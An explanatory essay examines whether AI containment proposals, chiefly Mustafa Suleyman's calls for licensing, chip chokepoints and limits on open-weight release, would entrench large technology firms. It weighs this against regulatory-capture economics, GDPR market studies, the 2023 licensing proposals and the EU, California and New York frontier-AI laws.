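# Do AI containment proposals protect big technology companies from open-source rivals?

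## The containment proposals and the charge against them

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), containment means keeping the technology's power and spread under human control through technical, legal and international measures. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, made the case for it in a book, several essays and interviews in 2023 and early 2024. He wanted governments to license the developers of the most capable systems, use the concentrated supply of advanced chips to slow development, and stop the most powerful future models from being released as free downloads. Critics answer that such rules would limit the competition that Microsoft, Google and the laboratories selling access to their own models face from cheaper rivals.

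The debate continues. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led watchdog to test frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for binding rules like those of the US aviation regulator, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has instead urged lawmakers to preserve access to downloadable models, Dille reported on December 2 in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

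### What Suleyman means by containment

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies." Suleyman described it in a radio interview, Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), as the ability to slow or completely stop any technology at any point in its development or use.

That is a very broad power, and Suleyman (2024) later explained in *Containment for AI* how he would use it. He wants to keep the technology safe and controlled while people go on using it, and would put AI in a sealed box only for things like rogue malware. The term "containment" comes from the Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan proposed to contain the Soviet Union, but Suleyman wrote that he seeks a balance between humans and their tools, not between rival states.

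Suleyman thinks containment is necessary because useful technologies get cheaper and spread. Gutenberg had the only printing press in Europe in the 1440s; fifty years later there were about 1,000. AI is spreading faster. Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer noted in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that open-source teams needed only three years to match OpenAI's GPT-3 with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. Suleyman sees this as a hazard because criminals get the cheap models too. For a business that buys AI, however, the same trend is price competition. Much of the dispute arises because a rule that slows the spread of a dangerous capability may also slow the spread of a cheaper product.

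The book ends with ten steps. Suleyman wants an Apollo-scale programme of research on technical safety, audits to check that safety measures work, and chokepoints used to gain time. He also wants critics of the technology to help build it, and companies to tie profit to a public purpose. He argues that governments should build technology as well as regulate it, and should agree on treaties comparable to those on nuclear weapons. He wants developers to share what they learn from failures, and popular movements to keep up the pressure. The tenth step is to make the other nine work together.

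Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs reviewed the book in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) and found many of these proposals naive. They doubted that any existing state or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world. This doubt about feasibility does not rule out the complaint about competition, because a rule that fails to stop a determined criminal can still keep a law-abiding start-up out of the market.

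### Licences and chokepoints

Most of the ten steps do not restrict who may compete, but licensing does, because a developer must get official permission before training or releasing a model. A duty to report or test is lighter, because the developer can comply and carry on without waiting for approval.

Suleyman called for licensing several times, but what he wanted licensed varied. He and Bremmer listed licensing requirements among the tools that AI would need within a few years. In a September 2023 interview, Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he argued that powerful AI systems in general should need a government licence, and cited aviation as a successful example. In an MIT Technology Review interview that same month, which Fortune (2023) reported, he suggested more narrowly that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system modifies and retrains itself, should be "a licensed activity",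 like the handling of anthrax. By January 2024 he was writing that containment "must include licensing regimes."

The difference matters for competition because a licence for self-improving systems would cover one hazardous line of research, while a licence for powerful systems in general would determine who can be in the business at all. Axios also reported his view that the reasoning behind export controls on China could apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. Of all his statements on licensing, this comes closest to what the critics fear.

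Yet when the podcast 80,000 Hours asked him in the same month which duties should become legally mandatory for major laboratories, he did not mention licences. He named audits of model size, a framework for harmful capabilities such as coaching in bioweapons, and a ban on the use of AI models in electioneering. He was also vague about when a licence would apply, so nobody can work out how many small developers it would cover. In the Axios interview, the closest he came to a threshold was saying that developers would welcome government involvement once models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of 2023.

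Suleyman's second proposal is to restrict AI hardware at compute chokepoints, the stages in the supply of computing power that so few firms control that restrictions there would affect nearly everyone. In the book, he points to the companies behind advanced chips, including the designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, and to the handful of firms that dominate cloud computing. The restrictions would slow development and give regulators and defensive technologies time to catch up. He and Bremmer added that governments could monitor chips and data centers with methods from arms control. Gordon (2023) reported in *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint' to force adoption* that Suleyman also wanted Washington to make buyers of Nvidia chips sign up to safety commitments.

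Chip controls have an obvious gap, which Suleyman and Bremmer admit. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but running it takes far less, so chip controls can do little to stop a model from spreading once its developer has published it. Closing that gap requires regulating publication.

### Open-weight and closed models

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer publishes the code and the training data. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through a service.

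Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary, illustrates the difference between open-weight and closed models with a five-person start-up. With an open-weight model, the start-up can copy the weights to its own server and run the model there. It needs no internet connection, reports to nobody and pays no fee for each use. It can retrain the model on its own documents and keep the same version for as long as it likes. A customer of a closed model must send its requests to a service the developer controls. If the developer raises the price, changes the model or withdraws it, the customer has no copy to keep using.

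People often use "open weights" and "open source" interchangeably, but the terms mean slightly different things. A programmer can read open-source software line by line, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way, so someone who downloads the model can use and alter it without understanding how it works. In 2023 Suleyman used "open source" for models such as Meta's Llama 2, which are open-weight models in the sense used here.

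The freedom that helps the start-up also creates the safety problem. A developer that has published its weights cannot take them back, and a downloader can try to train away the safeguards. People disagree about how easy that is. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Suleyman for 80,000 Hours, first called it trivial. Suleyman replied that it takes significant expertise, and Wiblin conceded that he had overstated how easy it is.

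### Limits on open release

None of the ten steps has open release as its heading. Suleyman has set out his position on it mainly in his other writing and in interviews. In a 2023 tweet, reproduced in *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI*, he warned that "naive open source", left unchecked, would "almost certainly cause catastrophe" in 20 years' time.

The tweet drew heavy criticism, and he qualified it in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He said he was talking about future generations of models, not those available at the time. He did not think the release of Llama 2 had materially increased the risk of catastrophe, partly because so much dangerous information was already on the web. He said of Llama 2 and similar models, "I think it's actually good that they're out there."

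Suleyman's other remarks limit this qualification. The models that worried him were 100 to 10,000 times larger than those of 2023. He expected Inflection AI, the company he ran at the time, to train models 100 times the size of the current frontier models within 18 months, and developers to be training models 1,000 times larger within three years. By that forecast, the first models in the worrying range would arrive around early 2025, long before the 20 years were up. When Wiblin argued that restrictions on open release should start now, in anticipation, Suleyman called that "totally correct."

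His reason was that very capable models would give individuals the kind of power that only organizations or states have today. In the same interview he called the danger of authoritarianism from concentrated power "equally bad," but he regarded the uncontrolled spread of power as the primary threat to the stability of nation-states.

He was much less clear about how to enforce a limit, and accepted a critic's comparison of the task to trying to stop the rain by catching it in your hands. His essay with Bremmer proposes the most concrete mechanism, an international body with the authority to take down an extremely dangerous model after someone uploads it, or to direct national authorities to do so. This emergency power would apply to particular models. A general ban on publishing weights above a certain capability would go much further and affect competition far more.

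### Suleyman's proposals and Microsoft's policy

Suleyman published his containment proposals before he joined Microsoft, so they cannot be read as the company's position. He left Google in 2022, co-founded Inflection AI, and was running it when he wrote *The Coming Wave*. The book came out in September 2023, and his essay on containment followed in January 2024. He joined Microsoft on March 19, 2024, when Nadella (2024) announced the appointment to staff in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*. Microsoft also hired most of Inflection's employees, according to *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (Bass, 2024).

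However, Suleyman's company, Inflection, stood to gain from some of the proposals in 2023, and he acknowledged a conflict of interest. Inflection offered the public a chatbot called Pi but kept the model behind it closed, and it expected to have 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running by that December. Microsoft, a cloud company, and Nvidia, a chip maker, were among the lead investors in its $1.3 billion funding round of June 2023, as Constellation Research's *Microsoft names Suleyman head of consumer AI, Microsoft AI* notes. These interests are a reason to examine the proposals closely, but they do not make them Microsoft's proposals.

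Since the move, he has kept using the word, but for a different purpose. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) called containment necessary, by which he meant the need to "secure and control" systems that surpass human abilities. He called for companies and governments to coordinate, but proposed nothing on licences, chips or open weights. One essay about what Microsoft AI intends to build cannot show that he has given up his earlier views. In July 2026, Microsoft joined Nvidia, Meta and others in a public letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*.

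### The charge in four premises

The complaint that containment protects big technology companies combines several claims, and people who make it do not always keep them apart. Set out in order, they are:

1. Containment rules raise barriers, because they add costs or require permission before a firm can train or release a model.
2. These barriers fall harder on developers of open-weight models than on developers of closed ones.
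3. As a result, incumbents (firms already strong in the market) make a lasting gain.
4. In the stronger version of the charge, incumbents seek the rules for that reason.

Licensing creates a barrier to entry almost by definition. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes a licence as "an act of exclusion", since the law bars anyone without one from the activity. But licensing doesn't necessarily burden open-source developers more than big companies. If a licence were required only for models that are extremely expensive to train, it might bind the largest closed laboratories and exempt most open-weight developers.

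Entrenchment here means a lasting gain for incumbents, which is even harder to establish because their interests differ. A closed-model laboratory loses business when customers switch to a model they can download for free. A cloud company can earn money by renting those customers the computers to run it, and a chip maker can sell to everyone involved. A limit on open release could therefore help OpenAI while hurting Nvidia.

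Many critics are worried about more than market share. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns of a society in which only those with the resources to train the most powerful models, or the willingness to steal them, have full access to them. Everyone else would get only what the owners chose to offer. This concern is about the rules' effects, so it would be just as serious if every supporter of the rules were sincere.

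The claim that incumbents seek the rules for their own advantage is about motives. It amounts to an accusation of regulatory capture, which means steering public rules toward the regulated industry's interest and away from the public interest. Suleyman and Bremmer warned governments against regulatory capture in an essay that also asked governments to give technology companies a place in making the rules.

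A rule's effects can differ from its supporters' motives. Suleyman could be entirely sincere and his licensing regime could still entrench the largest laboratories. A company could also lobby for a rule purely out of self-interest and gain nothing because its rivals found a way around it. Showing that a rule's supporters are self-interested, or that it entrenches large companies, would not settle whether the rule is worth having, because some loss of competition may be acceptable if the danger is great enough.

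Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Evidence of effects includes compliance costs, companies entering or leaving the market, and changes in prices and market shares. Where a rule has never been in force, the best substitute is experience with similar rules in other industries. Evidence of motives includes lobbying records, the changes companies request in draft laws, and the positions they take when a safety rule would cost them money. Public statements of concern are weak evidence of motive because sincere and self-interested advocates would make the same ones.

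## How a safety rule can strengthen the firms it regulates

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it better off if the rule costs its rivals more. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out how this happens, drawing on industries such as trucking, airlines and oil refining. Critics of AI containment rely on the same reasoning.

### Why companies sometimes want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries usually acquire their regulation and benefit from it. An industry could ask the government for money, but newcomers would then enter to claim a share. Control over entry keeps newcomers out, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek it. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in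 1938.

An industry can also seek rules against a substitute for its product. In the 1920s and 1930s trucks began to take freight from the railroads, and by the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and so competed with the railroads.

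Stigler then compared weight limits across the states and found that they tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks, where the railroads specialized in long hauls that trucks could not yet compete for, and where more of the highways had a high-quality surface. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The first two factors reflect the power of farmers and railroads, but the link with road surfaces suggests that the limits also protected the roads. The railroads' influence therefore does not prove that the rules had no public purpose.

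Regulation does not always favor large firms. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received only 3.8%. Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. That influence can also win them exemptions from costly rules.

A ProMarket retrospective fifty years later listed overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in Stigler's article. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of Stigler's claim, that a rule can make people safer on balance and still reduce competition (summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). For example, US drug companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and large established firms can bear that cost far better than small innovators. Peltzman's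 version fits the AI dispute better than Stigler's because it does not require showing that the safety purpose is a pretence.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained how sincere and self-interested people come to support the same rule. In 1976 he took a government job reviewing proposed regulations, and expected companies to oppose the costly ones. Instead, some of their representatives were afraid he would get rid of those rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition.

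Under this theory, the two groups need not conspire, and the Baptists were not necessarily wrong about alcohol. In the AI debate, a researcher who fears a catastrophe and a laboratory that fears cheap rivals could back the same bill.

Yandle also argued that regulators try to keep their own costs down, so they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. Such rules can burden large and small companies very differently, even though they look fair.

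### Raising rivals' costs

A company may welcome a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its rivals go out of business. Predatory pricing is expensive, and the later profits are uncertain. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the large company can then raise its price or sell more. A compulsory product standard, for example, may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the large company.

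One example is a wage agreement that covered a whole industry. The higher wages raised every firm's costs, but they hurt the smaller firms more because those firms relied on labor, while the dominant firms relied on machinery.

Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. The dominant firm is sure to gain if the rule raises the price it can charge for its existing output by more than it raises its average cost. In symbols, the condition is:

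ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ [(1 − σ) × εₛ])

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in what it costs the small firms to produce one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The terms ε and εₛ measure how strongly a change in price affects how much customers buy (ε) and how much the small firms produce (εₛ).

Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, the elasticities of demand (ε) and of the small firms' supply (εₛ) both equal 1, and a rule adds $10 to the small firms' cost per unit. The dominant firm can then charge about $3.33 more without losing sales, so it gains if the rule adds less than $3.33 to its own average cost. If customers would buy the same amount at any price, it can charge the full $10 more. The dominant firm gains less when customers can more easily do without the product.

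Customers usually lose, because higher costs mean higher prices. But Salop and Scheffman allowed that customers can be better off, even at a higher price, if the measure also makes people want the product more. A safety rule might have this effect if it gave buyers good reason to trust products they had avoided.

### Three channels for AI rules

Proposed AI rules could favor some firms over others by imposing a fixed compliance cost, restricting access to an input, or setting a condition that one business model cannot meet.

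Some compliance costs are fixed, meaning they are the same however much a firm sells. Examples are the costs of a team of safety testers, an outside audit or lawyers to prepare a license application. Hviid and Olczak noted in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that most of the theory on raising rivals' costs deals instead with costs that rise with output. A fixed cost gives a firm that stays in business no direct reason to produce less, so it helps large firms mainly by driving small ones out or discouraging new ones from starting.

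A safety rule can strengthen some firms by restricting their rivals' access to suppliers. AI developers need their own chips or time on someone else's. If a rule limits who may buy chips, a firm that already has a large stock gains an advantage over one that does not. The danger to competition is greater when the supplier also competes with its customers. Salop and Scheffman described how a dominant firm can buy a supplier and then charge its rivals more for what they need, giving up some profit on the supplies to earn more on the final product.

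The last channel does not depend on a firm's size. Suppose a rule requires every developer to monitor how people use its model and block illicit requests. Ball (2025) observed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers of open-weight models often cannot do this. A closed-model laboratory can comply by monitoring its own service, but an open-weight developer may be unable to comply, however much it spends, unless it stops releasing weights.

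So a remedy for one channel may do nothing for another. A subsidy could help a small firm pay for an audit, but not obtain chips that nobody is allowed to sell to it. An exemption for small firms would not help a large company that gives away its model weights.

### A compliance cost of $5 million

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to carry out tests and audits that cost a fixed $5 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, but 25% for a start-up with $20 million. Few start-ups could pay that for long without more money from investors.

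Now suppose the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost without the exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5 million (25% of revenue) | None |
| $499 million | $5 million (1%) | None |
| $501 million | $5 million (1%) | $5 million (1%) |
| $10 billion | $5 million (0.05%) | $5 million (0.05%) |

The exemption removes the start-up's burden and gives it a small advantage, since its larger rivals still pay. But it creates a problem for a company just below the threshold. If a company with $499 million in revenue sells $2 million more, it incurs $5 million in compliance costs. Assuming it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before those costs, its profit falls from $99.8 million to $95.2 million and does not recover until revenue reaches $524 million.

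How much this matters depends on how fast a company grows. A company growing by 5% a year would need about a year to make up the loss, and might put off expanding or sell itself to a larger company that already pays for compliance. A company that doubles its revenue every year would make up the loss in about a month. The jump is therefore a nuisance for firms near the threshold, but a much weaker barrier than a 25% charge on a start-up.

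Even so, the exemption weakens safety, because an AI start-up with little revenue may have billions of dollars from investors, enough to train a dangerous model while it remains exempt. Lawmakers can instead set a threshold based on the model, such as the amount of computing used to train it. Ball objected that the frontier moves too fast for this, so a threshold that covers only the leading models today will later cover far more, including models from smaller firms that may lack the means to comply. He would regulate the firms at the frontier, and a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would likewise regulate large AI developers instead of models or uses. Either approach would spare most small firms, but neither would help an open-weight developer large enough to be covered.

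### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, became enforceable on May 25, 2018. It limits how companies collect, share and use personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Economists have since studied its side effects on competition.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media tools. They took the most visited websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, and successfully scanned 27,303 of them. Their software opened each home page as if from France and recorded which vendors the browser contacted. They ran the scan just before the deadline and 13 more times by the end of 2018.

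One week after the deadline, the average website had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Websites mostly dropped smaller vendors. Market concentration rose by 17%, from 146 to 171 on an index that sums the squares of firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. A score of 171 is still very low, partly because the calculation treats all the vendors as one market. In advertising alone, the index rose by 25%, from 348 to 436.

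Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. Of the websites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration among companies other than Google and Facebook fell by 6%.

Their suggested explanation differs from the compliance-cost example. Websites may have kept the large vendors because those vendors had better products or seemed less legally risky. If so, exempting small vendors from the paperwork might not have helped them keep customers, because those customers would still have worried about being fined. Buyers of AI models could likewise choose a well-known supplier even where a rule exempts its smaller rivals.

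The effect did not last in most of the market. By the end of 2018, websites were using as many vendors as before, and overall concentration was within 1% of its starting level. Advertising, which had attracted the most attention from regulators, was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement. Ordinary growth may also have contributed to the return to normal, since the number of vendors per website had risen by about 6% in the year before the deadline.

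Johnson and colleagues had no comparable group of websites exempt from the law, because foreign websites with European visitors had to comply too. They therefore trusted the sudden change around the deadline more than the later figures. Three-quarters of the drop in vendors came within about two days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of another cause for such an abrupt change.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, found much larger effects among mobile apps. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the market, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the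 long run, without counting any gain in privacy. These figures do not show how much of the missing apps' business went to large companies.

Neither study's findings apply fully to AI. The GDPR covers almost anyone who handles personal data, including hobbyists who could give up an app at little loss. A rule for frontier models would cover a handful of developers that already spend heavily on training, so a similar number of exits is unlikely unless the rule also covers models far below the frontier. An app removed from the store is also no longer offered to new users, whereas people can keep sharing an open-weight model after its developer stops working on it.

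On the other hand, a licensing regime for AI could be harsher than the GDPR, which let companies operate without prior approval. The European evidence makes it plausible that a well-meant rule could help the largest firms, at least for a time, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the effect would be in AI.

### Is the risk of capture a reason to reject a rule?

Google and Facebook gained ground under the GDPR, but a firm can benefit from a law by coping with it better than its rivals do, without having captured it. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and that few authors have warned about it. The paper sets out the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably cause, then criticizes several proposals for preventing them. This argument supports caution about how governments regulate, but it would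 support not regulating at all only if someone showed that every version of a rule would either protect too little or give incumbents an unjust advantage.

Stigler's examples suggest when that might be true. The railroads' influence over truck weights was a reason to object to particular limits. Texas could have dropped the lower limit for trucks that competed with trains and kept one that protected its roads. The Civil Aeronautics Board is a harder case because it could decide which airlines existed. Better drafting might have narrowed that power, but as long as the board had it, the established airlines had a strong reason to influence its use.

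By this test, the risk of regulatory capture is a stronger objection to licensing than to a duty to report or test, because incumbents who sway a licensing official can keep a competitor out of the market. Under a reporting duty, they could still lobby for forms that are expensive to complete.

Some critics go further and reject new AI rules in general. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favors free markets, applied Yandle's theory to AI and accepted that many safety advocates are sincere. It argued that fierce competition gives the leading companies a motive to seek protection, with quality-adjusted prices for generative AI down about 80% since 2023. It proposed leaving more of the standard-setting to competing private bodies, with insurers and credit-rating agencies as models.

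But private bodies can be captured too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers paid the rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Competition between agencies did not prevent this, because an issuer could take its business to one that gave higher ratings.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) prefers to rely on existing general laws on fraud, contracts and liability for harm. He argues that laws written for a single technology are prone to capture by its best-organized companies, in this case the large technology firms. General laws are harder for one industry to influence because they apply to everyone. But liability for harm usually comes after the damage, and the containment proposals aim to prevent disasters that no payment could compensate for.

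Companies can also use accusations of regulatory capture to lobby against rules. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the same skepticism toward companies that oppose regulation as toward those that support it. A company that would lose money under a safety rule has a reason to say the rule favors its competitors, and it may be right. That depends on what the rule requires, whom it covers and which firms could comply.

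## Licensing and mandatory testing of frontier developers

Of the measures Suleyman proposed, licensing would give officials the most control over who competes. Some of the largest AI companies asked for it in 2023. The European Union, California and New York then passed laws that make developers test or report instead, without requiring official permission to train a model. On November 30, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) revived the idea in a different form, outlining a US law that would let the government stop a company from training a model it considered too dangerous.

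### How a licence would work

A licensing law must first define who needs a license. It could cover anyone whose model exceeds a set amount of training computation, called a compute threshold, or has a dangerous capability.

A compute threshold is easier to administer because developers can work out the figure before they start. A common approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same ability with less compute. A capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, targets the danger directly,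 but nobody can be sure what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it.

The applicant would then send the regulator its evidence, which might include test results and plans for preventing theft of the weights and misuse of the model. The regulator could check the paperwork, run its own tests or send the model to an outside laboratory.

Licensing and testing would delay a model's release. Suppose a start-up has $60 million and spends $5 million a month. A 90-day review would use up a quarter of its money before it could sell the new model. A large laboratory might lose more in sales, but it could keep selling its previous model while it waited. Slow officials would lengthen the delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* so slow that he needs a day to say hello.

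If a regulator refuses a licence before training, the developer has spent little, but the regulator has no finished model to examine. Waiting until the model is ready for release lets the regulator test it, but by then the developer has already paid to train it. Investors would have to allow for the risk of a late refusal, and they would probably worry less about a company that had obtained licences before.

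Other kinds of rule leave the developer freer to carry on:

| Rule | What the developer must do | If the regulator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give its name and basic facts about the model | It can proceed |
| Reporting | Disclose safety plans, test results or accidents | It can proceed |
| Mandatory testing | Test the model or let an outside body test it | It can proceed after the tests, unless the law also requires a pass |
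| Licensing | Apply and show that it meets the standard | It must wait |

Mandatory testing can therefore resemble either reporting or licensing, depending on who runs the tests. A developer that runs the tests itself and publishes the results still controls the release. If only a government laboratory can run them, a shortage of testers can hold up a model as effectively as a refusal would.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

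Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known request for licensing at a US Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. He proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. He said a threshold based on compute would be the easiest to use, but he would prefer one based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

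Sam Altman asked Congress not to slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects. A few days later, he and two colleagues repeated the point in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which opposed licences and audits for models below a high capability threshold. As written, the proposal would have made OpenAI one of the first companies to need a licence, while exempting most of its smaller rivals for as long as their models stayed below the threshold.

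Microsoft went further nine days after the hearing. Its *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) called for licences for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. Model developers would have to notify the government of large training runs, assess the risks, and have internal and outside experts test models before release. Data center operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards. Microsoft runs some of the world's largest data centers, so it was unusually well placed to get the licence it proposed. An office or university running a downloaded model on its own servers would have had much more trouble getting one, if the rule had applied to that model.

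In September 2023 two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework for a US AI law. They wanted an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, and gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as an example. Applicants would have had to register their models, test them before release, manage risks and report accidents. The framework also covered models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Congress did not enact it. If it had, with GPT-4's ability as the standard, the law would soon have applied to free models too, because Meta released the weights of a comparable model, Llama 3.1, in July 2024.

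Google disagreed with OpenAI and Microsoft about who should regulate AI. In comments to the US Commerce Department in June 2023, it opposed a "Department of AI" and preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, with technical guidance from a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A bank regulator would oversee AI in lending, for example, and a medical regulator would oversee AI in hospitals. A general licence would probably need the kind of new agency Google opposed, so the large companies were not all asking for the same barrier.

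*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed case for licensing. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write it. The paper argued that ordinary product rules might fail for frontier models because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards are hard to make reliable after release, and models can spread quickly to people who would misuse them. It recommended safety standards and a duty to register and report, and discussed licensing as a stronger way to enforce the standards. It also acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in a few developers.

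### The case against licensing developers

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, replied to that paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Besides warning about unequal access to powerful models, he argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A regulator that demands such a guarantee will therefore end up keeping the full model from the public. Howard would regulate uses instead. A company selling an AI system for diagnosing cancer would have to show that it works, but a person who trains or studies a model would need no permission.

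This approach suits harms that come from a known business with a product to sell. It works less well against the danger that concerned Anderljung and colleagues, that a criminal downloads a model to plan an attack. The attack is already illegal, and the criminal will not apply for permission to use the model. Howard thinks wide access to models also helps people defend themselves. Whether open access helps attackers or defenders more is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between computer viruses and biological ones.

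In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the knowledge needed to build large language models was already widespread and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability was falling fast. Regulators would have to monitor more developers each year, including those in other countries, while licensing would leave fewer suppliers in the law-abiding market. If thousands of products relied on the same two or three models, one flaw could affect all of them. They preferred to strengthen defenses against attackers, such as computer security and the screening of biological materials.

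Falling costs are a strong argument against a licence meant to keep a particular capability rare forever, but a weaker one against a licence that covers whatever is most advanced at the time. The cost of matching last year's best model keeps falling, but only a few companies can afford to build next year's, and those companies are easy to find. A frontier licence could give society a year or two to prepare before the same capability becomes cheap. How useful that time is depends on what governments and companies do with it.

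However, the threshold has to rise as the frontier advances, or the licence will come to cover smaller competitors as well, which is the problem Ball described. This widening coverage is the most realistic way a sincere proposal like Altman's could have entrenched the companies that asked for it.

### What became law

The first US rule was an October 2023 order by President Biden that required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the European Union had adopted its AI Act, and in 2025 California and New York passed their own laws.

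| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue or cost limit | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | None | Fewer duties below the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | No exemption |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million in yearly revenue | No exemption |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million | No exemption |

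The EU law has two tiers. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents, give information to businesses that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk." Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can run these tests itself and does not have to wait for approval. The Commission can later require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

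Providers of free and open-source models below that threshold need not prepare the technical documents or the information for other businesses. To qualify, they must publish the weights and allow people to use, change and share the model freely. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires special permission for services with very many users. Llama 3.1 does not qualify because Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

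European fines could take a larger share of revenue from small providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which comes to 75% of revenue for a company with €20 million a year and 3% for one with €10 billion. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a start-up would be unlikely to pay the maximum, but its investors could not rule it out.

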